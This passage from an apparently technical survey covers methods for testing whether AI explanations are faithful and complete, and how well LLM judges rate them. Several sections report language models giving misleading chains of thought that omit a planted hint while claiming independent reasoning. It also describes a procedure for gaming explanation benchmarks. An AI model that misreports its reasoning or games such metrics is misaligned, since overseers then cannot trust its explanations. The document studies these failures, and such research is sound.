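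An evaluator should therefore count ties separately. A metric that gets 20 pairs right, gets 2 wrong and ties on 78 has a causal diagnosticity of 0.20, or 0.59 if each tie counts as half. When it distinguishes the explanations, it is right ten times out of eleven. Zaman and Srivastava reasonably conclude that graded metrics are more diagnostic than yes-or-no ones, but their figures exaggerate the gap.

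A simulatability test with related questions, such as the normalized simulatability gain, might do better on this benchmark. A model with the planted fact that Rihanna is a lawyer should say "yes" when asked whether she is one, and only the faithful explanation would help a predictor anticipate that answer. The seven metrics did not include this kind of test, the correlational tests or unlearning.

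The benchmark also depends on the edits having worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the other one. It nearly always was on fact checking, but less than half the time on the analogies, probably because the planted facts contradicted very well-known ones. The 94% and 90% for CC-SHAP on the analogies are therefore hard to interpret. The check is also weak when the planted fact is in the prompt, because text that repeats the prompt is predictable whether or not the model used the fact. A more direct check would be to change the planted fact and see whether the answer changes.

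### Other ways to get a known answer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose tasks in which the model's output reveals which intermediate steps it must have computed. Their benchmark, BonaFide, contains 3,066 labelled chains of thought from ten models on 13 tasks. Most metrics performed close to chance, and they did worse on longer chains. The best result for whole chains was an AUROC of 0.70, meaning the metric would rank a random faithful chain above a random unfaithful one 70% of the time. The best result for single steps was 0.59, from a different metric. Both metrics needed a lot of computation, and neither did well on both whole chains and single steps.

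Training can also produce models whose reasons are known. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained Qwen 3 models to make decisions that followed known preferences, but didn't train them to describe those preferences. At one point in training, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.82 on its decisions but only about 0.25 on the faithfulness of its self-reports. Later in training, it scored 0.92 on decisions and 0.83 on faithfulness. The two versions differ much more in how faithfully they describe themselves than in how well they decide, so a good faithfulness test should tell them apart.

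A third approach relies on human labels. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares metrics with people's judgements of chains of thought from four models. On its logic questions, agreement between those judgements and the method of cutting the reasoning short ranged from −0.15 to 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined the same labels and found that one common metric tended to rank unfaithful explanations above faithful ones (AUROC 0.35). The metric removes each step in turn and records how far the answer's probability moves, on the assumption that the answer should depend on a faithful chain. A likely reason for the reversed ranking is that a model that has solved a problem can work out a missing step again, whereas an argument built around a fixed answer stops supporting that answer when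 a step is missing.

Human labels are a doubtful standard because annotators see only the text and may confuse bad reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. Of the chains labelled unfaithful, 69% ended in a wrong answer, and whether the answer was wrong predicted the label at least as well as any algorithmic metric. However, Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversed ranking on cases with planted hints, where the labels came from an experiment, so the human labels cannot fully explain the reversal.

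### Why metrics disagree about the same explanation

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two metrics to the same self-explanations from four models on six datasets. The first metric averages three checks, including whether the model's output indicates that it lacks information once key words are removed. The second rewrites the explanation to support another answer and checks whether the model switches to that answer. The two metrics gave conflicting results for 50% of the explanations, ranging from 36% to 67% depending on the model and dataset.

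Some of that conflict comes from the cut-off. The first metric produces a graded score, and Dhaini and colleagues called an explanation faithful if its score reached the 75th percentile for its dataset and model. If one metric passes a quarter of the explanations and the other passes three quarters, they must disagree on at least half, even if they rank the explanations identically. On the maths problems, the cut-off passed at least 63% of Mistral's explanations instead of about a quarter, so many of them must have tied at the threshold.

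The choice of metric affected accuracy when Dhaini and colleagues used the highest-scoring explanations as worked examples in prompts. For Mistral on the maths problems, selecting examples by the first metric lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points compared with selecting them at random, while selecting by the second lowered it by 41.

A more basic cause is that the metrics define faithfulness differently. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) separates metrics that edit the text from those that alter the model's stored knowledge, and treats the two as measuring different aspects of faithfulness. In their other 2025 paper, on planted hints, Zaman and Srivastava used both methods to test chains of thought that had failed to mention a hint. Replacing the text with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases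 in many settings, and in up to 60%. Unlearning, which alters stored knowledge, found an influential step in at least half of the chains it could evaluate from one Llama model. These results do not contradict one another, because a chain can affect the answer and still leave out the hint.

The exact scoring formula seems to matter less than the definition. In *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), three ways of scoring the same intervention correlated with one another at 0.67 or higher.

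The length of a reasoning chain can also distort a metric. Angdembay and colleagues tested a metric that counts the steps in a chain that do not follow from what came before. It appeared to detect unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers, but longer chains have more steps to count, and the effect disappeared when the researchers used the proportion of such steps instead.

The rule for deciding what counts as a mention is another source of conflict. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the 10,276 cases in which a planted hint had changed a model's answer:

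| Classifier | All models | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74.4% | 97.5% | 66.5% |
| Keyword search, then three language models | 82.6% | 98.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 68.3% | 81.0% |

By the second classifier, Qwen ranks first of the twelve models and OLMo ninth. By the third, Qwen is seventh and OLMo third.

Young traces the difference to chains such as one in which the model mentions the professor's suggestion of B, then says that careful analysis also leads to B. A keyword search counts this as disclosure. Sonnet does not, because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's stricter one seems closer to faithfulness. In all these cases, the model had given another answer without the hint, so a claim to have reached B independently is probably misleading.

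### How far planted reasons resemble real ones

A planted reason is usually a single fact or rule that fits in a sentence, whereas the reasons a model acquires in ordinary training may involve many weak influences that no sentence can describe. The false explanations in these benchmarks are also further from the truth than most, since they cite a fact the model was never given. Real explanations more often go wrong by exaggerating a minor factor or omitting a major one, as in the heart-disease case, so a metric that detects invented reasons may still miss exaggerated ones.

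Angdembay and colleagues tested whether simple classifiers trained to recognise artificial unfaithful reasoning from models' activations also work on more natural cases, the human-labelled chains. Classifiers trained on cases made by telling a model to answer first and justify the answer afterward did not work on these chains, but those trained on planted hints worked in some settings. Hints may produce more realistic cases because they change what the model does without telling it to pretend.

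Failure on a planted case is more informative than success. If a metric misses a single planted reason that the evaluator has confirmed the model uses, there is little basis for trusting it on subtler reasons. Success shows only that the metric works when the reason is simple.

### What to do when metrics conflict

An evaluator should first check whether the metrics measure the same thing. Editing and unlearning test whether the answer depends on the chain of thought. Someone looking for hidden bias needs to know whether the explanation omits an influence on the answer, and should change the input to find out. An average of the two results would not measure either property. Sun likewise concludes that no single metric suffices for all tasks and applications.

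When metrics meant to measure the same thing give conflicting results, the evaluator can test them by giving the model a known rule for the task, such as instructing the heart-disease model to diagnose disease in anyone over 60. The evaluator first changes the patients' ages to confirm that the model follows the rule, then writes a true and a false explanation of similar length for each of at least 100 patients and counts how many pairs each metric ranks correctly. The evaluator should drop any metric that does no better than guessing or ranking the explanations by word count.

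If the surviving metrics still conflict, Dhaini and colleagues recommend treating the disagreement as measurement uncertainty and reporting it. Young similarly advises publishing the classifier's full instructions and giving a range, such as 70% to 83%, instead of one number. A range is of little help when a decision depends on a single explanation. In that case, the evaluator can set the scores aside and go back to the measured effects, because the finding that a younger patient gets a different diagnosis does not depend on any metric for explanations.

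## Measuring what an explanation leaves out

An explanation can contain only true statements and still omit the factor that decided the case. To measure omissions, an evaluator needs a list of what the explanation should contain, but not all scores called "completeness" use the same list. Strict completeness scores compare the text with the factors that influenced the model's output. Many studies instead check whether the text restates all of its source data, such as every row of a SHAP table. Questionnaires about perceived completeness use no list. If a SHAP table wrongly leaves out a patient's age, an explanation could restate the whole table and satisfy a cardiologist without mentioning that age influenced the output.

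### Precision, recall and weighted coverage

To measure completeness in the strict sense, the evaluator first finds each factor's effect by changing the input, then sets a threshold above which an effect counts as influence. Precision is the share of the mentioned factors that were influential. Recall is the share of the influential factors that the explanation mentions. Weighted coverage needs no threshold, because it adds up the effects of the mentioned factors and divides by the total:

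$$\text{precision}=\frac{|M\cap I|}{|M|}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|M\cap I|}{|I|}\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{i\in M}e_i}{\sum_{i}e_i}$$

Here *M* is the set of mentioned factors, *I* the set of influential ones, and *eᵢ* the size of factor *i*'s effect. (Chen and colleagues' "precision" is a different score, for predictions about related questions.)

In the heart-disease case, a threshold of 10 points makes age (40), chest pain (30) and the ST segment (20) influential. The explanation cites chest pain, the ST segment and cholesterol, so precision is 2/3 and recall is also 2/3. Weighted coverage is (30 + 20 + 5) / 100 = 55%. Other thresholds give very different results for the same sentence:

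| Threshold | Influential factors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | all five | 3/3 | 3/5 |
| 10 points | age, chest pain, ST segment | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 25 points | age, chest pain | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 35 points | age | 0/3 | 0/1 |

An evaluator who picks the threshold after seeing the explanation can therefore get almost any score. It is safer to set the threshold in advance, above the noise, and to report results for one or two other thresholds.

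Recall also weights all influential factors equally. If the sentence had omitted the ST segment instead of age, precision and recall would both still be 2/3, but coverage would rise to 75%. The best explanation with three factors would cover 90%. Age is the worst factor to omit, because a reader who relies on the explanation will misjudge a younger patient's result by 40 points.

Coverage has weaknesses too. It depends on which factors the evaluator lists. If nobody had thought to test age, the same sentence would cover 55 of 60 points, or 92%, and its recall would be perfect. Noise, by contrast, lowers the score. Because coverage ignores the direction of an effect, a factor that does nothing will still appear to move the answer by about 6 points on average with 50 runs of each version. Twenty such factors on the list would cut coverage from 55% to about 26%. More runs, or a rule that sets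 effects within the noise to zero, would prevent this.

Several tests in earlier sections measure only recall. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* sorts factors by whether they were influential and whether the explanation mentioned them, and notes that the word-insertion and planted-hint tests cover only the influential ones.

### Deleting the stated factors together

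Measuring factors one at a time can miss two that substitute for each other. If a patient's age and chest pain are each enough for the model to answer "disease", changing only one would not change the answer, so neither would count as influential.

Deleting everything the explanation names at once avoids this problem. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a set of seven datasets for testing explanations, defined two scores on this principle:

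$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

The model assigns probability *m(x)ⱼ* to its original answer *j* when given the whole input *x*. The explanation *r* is a selection of passages from *x*, and *x* \ *r* is the rest of the input. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the passages makes the original answer much less likely, and low sufficiency, because the passages alone keep that answer almost as likely. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a lower score means a more sufficient explanation.

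Suppose deleting chest pain, the ST segment and cholesterol from the patient's description lowers the share of "disease" answers from 85% to 30%, while keeping only those three lowers it to 40%. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.55, and sufficiency is the second, 0.45. The stated factors clearly mattered, but without age they produce the "disease" answer less than half as often as the full description does.

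Both scores need a baseline, because deleting almost any words can disturb a model. DeYoung and colleagues compared words chosen by LIME with words chosen at random, averaging the scores over deletions of 1% to 50% of the text. On film reviews, which average 774 tokens, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random words. On a sentence comparison task averaging 16 tokens, it was 0.437 for LIME and 0.081 for random words. LIME's advantage in sufficiency on that task was smaller, at 0.389 against 0.487 for random words (lower is better).

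The datasets also include passages that people marked as evidence. Precision and recall against these passages measure an explanation's plausibility. On the film reviews, the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it links each word to others, matched the human markings better than LIME did, but the words LIME selected had more influence on the model's output.

To apply the two scores to prose, an evaluator has to decide which parts of the input each sentence refers to. This is easy for "cholesterol" and hard for "the overall clinical picture". *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extends the scores to written explanations for tasks that combine images and text.

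Developers can also game the scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects whether passages have been removed from an input and adjusts the model's confidence accordingly. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's performance on the task. The scores are therefore poor evidence about a model that someone has trained or modified to do well on them.

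### Texts with a table behind them

When a language model puts SHAP values into words, the evaluator has a table to compare the text with. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, used GPT-4o both to write such texts and to grade them. The grading rubric for completeness has three levels:

- **0:** the text omits at least one feature in the table.
- **1:** the text includes every feature but lacks a value or the direction of a contribution.
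- **2:** the text includes every feature, value and direction.

Accuracy is a separate grade of 0 or 1, and a text that omits features can still get a 1. On 50 texts that people had graded for completeness, GPT-4o gave the same grade to 48 and marked the other two down from 2 to 1. This 96% agreement is probably optimistic, because Zytek and colleagues had adjusted the grading prompt on the same 50 texts until it did well. The grader also failed on a dataset about malicious PDF files, giving every text 0 for accuracy. The texts used phrases such as "larger file size", but the grader had no information about typical sizes.

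The rubric suits a short table in which every item matters. It would give a 0 to the heart-disease explanation, but also to a text that omitted only blood pressure, which changes the answer by 5 points. *NEURON* reports both a strict measure and a weighted one. Its texts about heart-failure patients covered 94% of the attribution but gave the correct name, value and direction for only 72% of the required items. The total used to calculate the 94% excludes features with very small attributions and an abstract numerical summary of the patient's medical codes that has no plain-language name.

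Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, introduced the method of extracting each feature's rank, sign and value from a text and comparing them with the table. For each of the three, the score is

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\text{extracted entries that match the table}}{\text{all extracted entries}}$$

The calculation ignores any value that the text does not state, so a text that states only one value scores 100% if that value is correct. Like precision, the formula does not penalise omissions. Rank agreement is stricter than it looks, because swapping two of four features counts as two errors and halves the score.

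GPT-4o did the extraction. It flagged all 60 texts that the researchers had generated from scrambled tables, and eight of the 60 texts they had written themselves. Seven of those eight did contain a mistake or an ambiguity. The main comparison used 20 cases from each of three datasets, on football awards, credit risk and student results. The writers received only the four most important features.

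| Writer | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 97.5% | 96.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.2% | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| Mistral Large | 89.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.4% | 95.8% | 99.3% |

With a shorter prompt that did not stress rank and sign, rank agreement fell to between 64% and 80%.

In some tables, the researchers had reversed every sign, so a model that followed its table would have disagreed with the original on every feature. Instead, 15% to 31% of the signs matched the original, which suggests that the models sometimes wrote what seemed sensible rather than what the table contained. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* found a related pattern in newer models. In 86% of sign errors, the text presented a feature that favoured the person as a reason for the adverse decision. For example, having no checking account sounds bad for a borrower but counted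 in the applicant's favour.

Omissions can mislead as much as reversed signs. The credit text in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* reversed three signs and also left out the loan amount, which had raised the applicant's risk. The table identifies both kinds of error, so software can also correct them. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* describes a system in which one language model looks up the right entry for each error and gives the writer instructions for revising the text.

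### Accuracy without any attributions

An explanation's grade for accuracy may depend very little on the attributions supplied to its writer. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this with 660 explanations of weekly electricity forecasts. Three language models wrote the explanations for four forecasting models, using eight ways of prompting and either SHAP values, LIME values or no attributions. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 graded the texts from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

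| Attributions supplied | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 |

The accuracy criterion was meant to measure faithfulness to the attributions, but texts written without them scored almost the same. Their writers could still correctly report the forecast, the feature values and the model's past errors, which they had been given. The criterion evidently measured whether a text restated what its writer had received. It would have been better to compute the SHAP values for those forecasts too and calculate how much of the total each text covered.

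The choice of language model to write the explanations accounted for half of the variation in their relevance to experts, while the choice between SHAP, LIME and no attributions accounted for 2%. Average scores were 4.66 for DeepSeek-R1, 4.29 for GPT-4o and 3.90 for a small Llama model. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two graders, which may have raised its score. Without attributions, explanations of SARIMAX scored 4.10, the lowest of the four forecasting models, even though SARIMAX is a classical statistical model whose coefficients people can read directly.

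### A faithful copy of a faulty table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that their scores reflect faithfulness to the model only if the SHAP table is itself faithful. If the table in the heart-disease case wrongly swapped the figures for age and cholesterol, giving age 5 points and cholesterol 40, the sentence about chest pain, the ST segment and cholesterol would cover 90% of the table. A system that checked the text against the table would approve the sentence, even though it would still cover only 55% of the measured effects.

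One recent test suggests that such errors can be large. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 internal features of a language model with the measured effects of changing those features directly. The sizes of the SHAP values correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the sizes of the effects, depending on the type of classifier, and their directions were not significantly related. Internal features are very different from ages and blood pressures, so these figures are weak evidence of how SHAP performs on patient records. But an evaluator can run the same comparison on patient records by changing the highest-ranked factors in a sample of cases before grading any text against the table.

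### Questions drawn from the explanation

*LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025), a set of measures for medical explanations, includes a score that needs neither a table nor measured effects. A large language model reads an explanation and writes several questions based on it. The model that produced the explanation then marks each question 1 if the explanation can answer it and 0 if it cannot. The score is the share of questions marked 1.

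Shailya and colleagues classify this as a measure of faithfulness, but the heart-disease explanation would score 100% despite leaving out age. Reasonable questions would be which symptom, which part of the electrocardiogram and which blood value point to heart disease, and the explanation answers all three. No question will be about age, because age isn't in the text the questions come from. In the epilepsy example, the false explanation about blood results would score just as well.

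Scores were low across six models with up to 8 billion parameters, ranging from 0.11 to 0.21 on questions about pain treatment and from 0.15 to 0.51 on questions about medical research. An explanation should usually contain the answers to questions about its own content, so the low scores may mean that these small models had difficulty marking their own texts, or that the explanations were incoherent. Some of the models did produce irrelevant dialogue instead of an answer.

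The final LExT score makes the measure harder to interpret. It averages the question score with two other tests to get a figure for faithfulness, *F*, and combines that with a figure for plausibility, *P*:

$$T=\frac{P+F}{2}-\frac{(P-F)^2}{2(P+F)}=\frac{2PF}{P+F}$$

The combined score is the harmonic mean of plausibility and faithfulness, which penalises a large gap between the two. Llama 3 scored 0.66 on the pain questions, with a plausibility of 0.76 and a faithfulness of 0.58. The formula cannot correct the score if the faithfulness component measures something else.

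The question-answering format is still useful if the evaluator instead writes one question for each influential factor, such as "Did the patient's age affect the answer, and in which direction?" The heart-disease explanation would answer two of the three questions, and its score would equal its recall.

### The cost of saying more

Adding age and blood pressure to the heart-disease explanation would raise recall and coverage to 100%, but precision would fall from 2/3 to 3/5. An evaluator who reports only recall or coverage therefore gives developers a reason to list everything. Reporting precision and word count as well shows when they have done so.

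The trade-off shows up in Zytek and colleagues' experiments. They graded conciseness by length, with a limit set in words per feature. A text within the limit gets 4 points, a text twice as long as the limit gets none, and the grade falls steadily in between. With three features and a limit of 12 words per feature, a text of 36 words would get 4 points and one of 54 words would get 2. They then varied the examples in the writer's prompt. "Generated" examples are texts that GPT-4o had written and graded highly. The table rescales both grades to a maximum of 4.

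| Examples in the prompt | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 0.85 |
| One handwritten | 3.51 | 3.75 |
| Five handwritten | 3.29 | 3.67 |
| One handwritten, three generated | 3.80 | 3.73 |

The writer learned from short examples to be brief, and left out some features, values or directions. Adding examples that were both short and complete restored much of the missing information.

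*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) could measure completeness unusually well because the software it explains can list the exact set of conflicting requirements that rule out an alternative plan. On one planning problem, explanations mentioned 64% of these requirements. When the prompt also showed how the requirements were connected, this rose to 84%, but the average length grew from 62 to 82 words. A standard readability index stayed at about 21, or roughly 21 years of education, but it depends on sentence length and long words, so it doesn't measure the effort of reading more sentences. With fewer than five conflicting requirements, the language model could mention them all without extra help.

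Training models to give more faithful explanations can lead them to leave more out. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* reports that training made models more likely to mention a planted influence when it had changed their answer than when it had not, with the correlation between mention and effect rising from near zero to as high as 0.66. Their explanations also became shorter, especially when they did not mention the planted influence. This improves precision, but the paper warns that it may remove context a human overseer needs.

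Whether a fuller explanation helps readers is a separate question. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues studied 17 people using a music recommender and varied the explanations' completeness separately from their soundness, meaning how truthfully each part described the system. The recommender chose songs using 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed examples of those trees, and the least sound replaced them with a rule based on a single feature, such as loudness. The most complete explanations added an overview of the whole process, the system's confidence in each choice, and more of the listeners whose tastes it had used.

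The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10, based on correct and incorrect statements about the system. Three of the four highest scores came from people given explanations that were both sound and complete. People given sound but incomplete explanations were among the lowest scorers. They focused much of their attention on the detailed trees and had more unanswered questions. People given complete but unsound explanations considered them well worth the effort, but the three lowest trust scores came from that group.

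Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, but each group had only four or five people, so the finding is tentative. The more complete explanations also contained additional kinds of information, so the benefit may have come from the overview in particular. Participants spent up to two hours with a researcher and had paper sheets to consult, whereas someone glancing at a loan decision may not read past the first sentence.

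The participants were poor judges of what was missing. All of them at some point assumed that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the tone of a singer's voice, even though they had a full list of its inputs. When they rated how accurate and how complete their explanations were, the two ratings differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Even participants whose explanations were complete but inaccurate rated them as slightly more accurate than complete.

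A possible reason is that people judge completeness by looking for a single coherent account, as *How people detect incomplete explanations* proposes. The paper predicts that a chain in which A causes B and B causes C will seem more complete than an account in which A causes both B and C. If so, "age stiffens the arteries, and stiff arteries strain the heart" could seem complete to a cardiologist even though it omits the chest pain and the ST segment, which together affected the model's answer more than age did.

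## Using a language model as the judge

Human ratings of explanations are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers now have a language model, called an LLM judge, rate the explanations instead. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 classify 10,276 chains of thought for a total of $48.99. Explingo's grader was an LLM judge with a SHAP table to compare each text with, but many judges receive only the explanation, some background and a list of questions.

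### Setting up a judge

1. **Write a rubric.** Ask about one property at a time and describe what each grade means. A request to rate "quality" leaves the model to decide what quality is.
2. **Decide what the judge will see.** This can include the input, the explained model's answer, the explanation, and any measurements of what drove the answer.
3. **Choose a persona if the ratings should represent a particular reader.** A sentence such as "you are an end user with no technical background" is typical. Its wording should stay the same throughout.
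4. **Fix the settings.** These are the model version, the prompt, the format of the reply and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words.
5. **Run each rating several times** and report the spread.
6. **Compare a sample of the ratings with people's.**

A language model's ratings of the same explanation can vary a lot between runs. Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, had 14 models rate explanations of film recommendations five times each at a low temperature of 0.3. Three models gave identical ratings in more than 70% of cases, but eight did so in fewer than half, and MiniMax M2.5 in only 16%. Setting the temperature to zero hides most of this variation but doesn't make the ratings more accurate.

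The second step determines what the ratings can measure. A language model can assess from the text alone whether an explanation is clear and fits common knowledge, but like a human reader, it has no access to what happened inside the explained model. A judge given only the heart-disease explanation could not detect that age had been left out.

### XAI-Arena

In *XAI-ARENA*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure on a large scale. They trained four types of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, on synthetic data and three real datasets about breast tumours, telecom customers and house prices. They explained the models with five methods. SHAP, LIME and DiCE explain single predictions, DiCE by listing changes to the input that would alter the output. The other two summarise a model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

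GPT-5.4 took the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight properties, producing 17,252 records with eight ratings each. The explanations were the direct outputs of the methods, such as lists of feature weights, sometimes with a chart. None was free prose, so the results may not carry over to written explanations, where style could affect the ratings more.

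One of the prompts shows how little information the judge had. It contained a logistic regression model's prediction that a telecom customer had a 90% chance of staying, five facts about the customer, and three sets of changes that would supposedly reverse the prediction. In one set, the customer's total charges rose from about 221 to 8,285. The question about faithfulness was "How closely does the explanation reflect the real reasoning of the ML model?" GPT-5.4 could not run the model on the changed records to check whether the prediction reversed.

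The prompt named the explanation method and the type of model, and differences between methods accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings. Little of the variation could therefore reflect differences between good and bad explanations from the same method. SHAP scored highest and LIME lowest, 2.2 points behind. GPT-5.4 may have relied on what it had learned about SHAP's reputation, which an evaluator could test by labelling LIME's output as SHAP's. Adding a chart to the text also raised the average rating on all eight properties, including faithfulness, even though a chart doesn't change what drove the prediction.

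Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's ratings with those of 48 adults recruited online. Each adult rated six explanations of the prediction for one telecom customer. Four of the explanations were text only, and their average ratings on eight properties gave 32 pairs of human and GPT-5.4 scores. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was .693.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. If people and GPT-5.4 both tend to score clarity higher than usefulness, pooling the eight properties will produce a correlation even if the two disagree about which explanations are better. Within each property, there are only four explanations to compare. The correlation for faithfulness was .80, but two random rankings of four items would match at least that well one time in six. The correlation for actionability, how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step, was −.89.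 The comparison also averaged over the four personas, so it did not test whether GPT-5.4 playing a manager rates explanations as managers do.

### Faithfulness ratings and a removal test

The human raters could not see the models' computations either, so their ratings can't confirm that GPT-5.4 recognised faithful explanations. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues therefore also compared the faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME with MoRF (most relevant first), a measure that uses the model being explained. MoRF removes features in the explanation's order of importance and records how much the model's output changes after each removal. The score is the area under the resulting curve.

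Suppose removing a factor in the heart-disease case has the same effect as changing it. If an explanation ranks age first, the first removal moves the answer by 40 points. If it ranks cholesterol first, the first removal moves the answer by 5. If the curve plots the drop in output, as the paper's description suggests, the more faithful ranking has the larger area. Good ratings should then correlate positively with the score.

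The actual correlation was −.127, which is slightly in the wrong direction unless the curve plots the output that remains, in which case a faithful ranking has a small area and the correlation should be negative. The sign hardly matters, because a correlation of this size accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the rankings. The correlation was −.004 for classification models alone and −.156 for regression models, and neither was statistically significant. MoRF is an imperfect standard because removing features can create unnatural inputs, which may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, the result gives no reason to treat GPT-5.4's ratings as a measure of faithfulness.

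The same ratings had a correlation of .749 with stability, which is how little an explanation's ranking of the features changes when the input changes slightly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that the explanation method is a likely confound, because SHAP was generally both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. If every SHAP explanation had a stability of about 0.9 and a rating of about 5, and every LIME explanation had about 0.6 and 3, the pooled correlation would be very high even with no relation between stability and ratings within either method. Calculating the correlation separately for SHAP and LIME would show whether the two are related within each method. Stability is also different from faithfulness, since explanations that attributed every diagnosis to cholesterol would be perfectly stable, whatever the model actually used.

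Agreement between judges is no better as a check. GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings correlated at .71 with Claude Opus 4.7's and at .57 with Mistral Small 4's, but the three models would also agree if they had all learned the same opinion of SHAP.

### How well judges match people

An LLM judge can still be useful for predicting what readers will think of an explanation, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a small Mistral model and 38 people to tell two species of iris apart using four measurements. The models and people received a LIME table, examples of similar flowers, or no explanation. They named the species and then rated five statements about understanding, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust.

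On understanding, neither GPT-4o nor Mistral differed significantly from people for either kind of explanation. On the other four properties, GPT-4o differed significantly from people only for the similar flowers, and Mistral only for the LIME tables. Some differences may have been too small to detect with 38 people.

Wang and colleagues also collected 38 responses from each model, to match the number of people. For GPT-4o, the variation between the three conditions was more than 5,000 times the variation among responses within a condition, while for people the ratio was below 30. GPT-4o's 38 responses must have been nearly identical. They measure how consistent one model is and can't represent the range of opinion among 38 readers. GPT-4o also rated the explanations as much more useful than no explanation, although they made no difference to its accuracy at naming the species.

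Wardatzky and colleagues ran a larger study, in which 14 language-model judges produced nearly nine million ratings of explanations written from 18 prompts, and 216 people rated a sample from five of those prompts. The judges agreed only modestly with people on individual ratings. Grok 4.1 Fast, the judge closest to the human ratings, scored 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People agreed with one another even less, scoring between 0.04 and 0.11. Because individual readers differ so much, a judge can at best match the average reader.

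People and judges also shared the serious weakness of ranking the accurate explanations last. These came from the only one of the five prompts that told the writer how the recommender had chosen the film. People's favourites came from a prompt that included neither the viewer's past films nor the recommender's reasons, so the writer had to invent both. The judges preferred explanations based on the viewer's history but not the recommender's reasons. The accurate explanations were also the shortest, at about 28 words, which may partly explain their low scores.

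### Replacing the participants in a user study

Some researchers have language models do every task a study participant would do. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier user study with seven models in place of its participants. The study compared causal explanations, which state why a result occurred, with counterfactual ones, which state what would have changed it. Half of the cases were familiar (whether a driver was over the alcohol limit) and half were unfamiliar (whether a chemical was safe). Participants rated how helpful each explanation was, then predicted the system's answers to new cases and rated their own confidence.

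The original study tested the effects of familiarity, explanation type and the two combined on each of the three tasks, giving nine statistical outcomes. The best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six of the nine. Qwen matched every outcome on the prediction task, and all the models did worst on confidence. Larger models did not always do better, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 matched the human study more closely than the 70-billion-parameter version.

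Models generally came closer to the human results when their earlier answers stayed in context. Averaging several runs improved the match in 11 of 14 comparisons and left the other three unchanged. But Bombassei De Bona and colleagues needed the human results to identify the best models and settings. An evaluator with a new explanation and no user study would not know which six of nine conclusions to believe. The original study may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the match look better than it is.

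A more defensible use of a language model is to screen many versions of an explanation before testing the best few on people. Hu Fleischhauer et al. and Wardatzky et al. both recommend this. Screening is safe only if the judge doesn't systematically reject accurate versions, as the judges of film recommendations did.

### Length, fluency and the judge's own style

In Wardatzky and colleagues' study, longer explanations received higher ratings, with a correlation of .51 for the language-model judges and .46 for people. Part of this preference could be legitimate, because longer texts may contain more useful information. The judges' ratings also seem mostly to reflect a preference that people share. Ratings rose as text became harder to read too, but here the judges differed more from people. The correlation between ratings and a standard readability score, on which lower scores mean harder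 text, was −.53 for the judges and −.31 for people.

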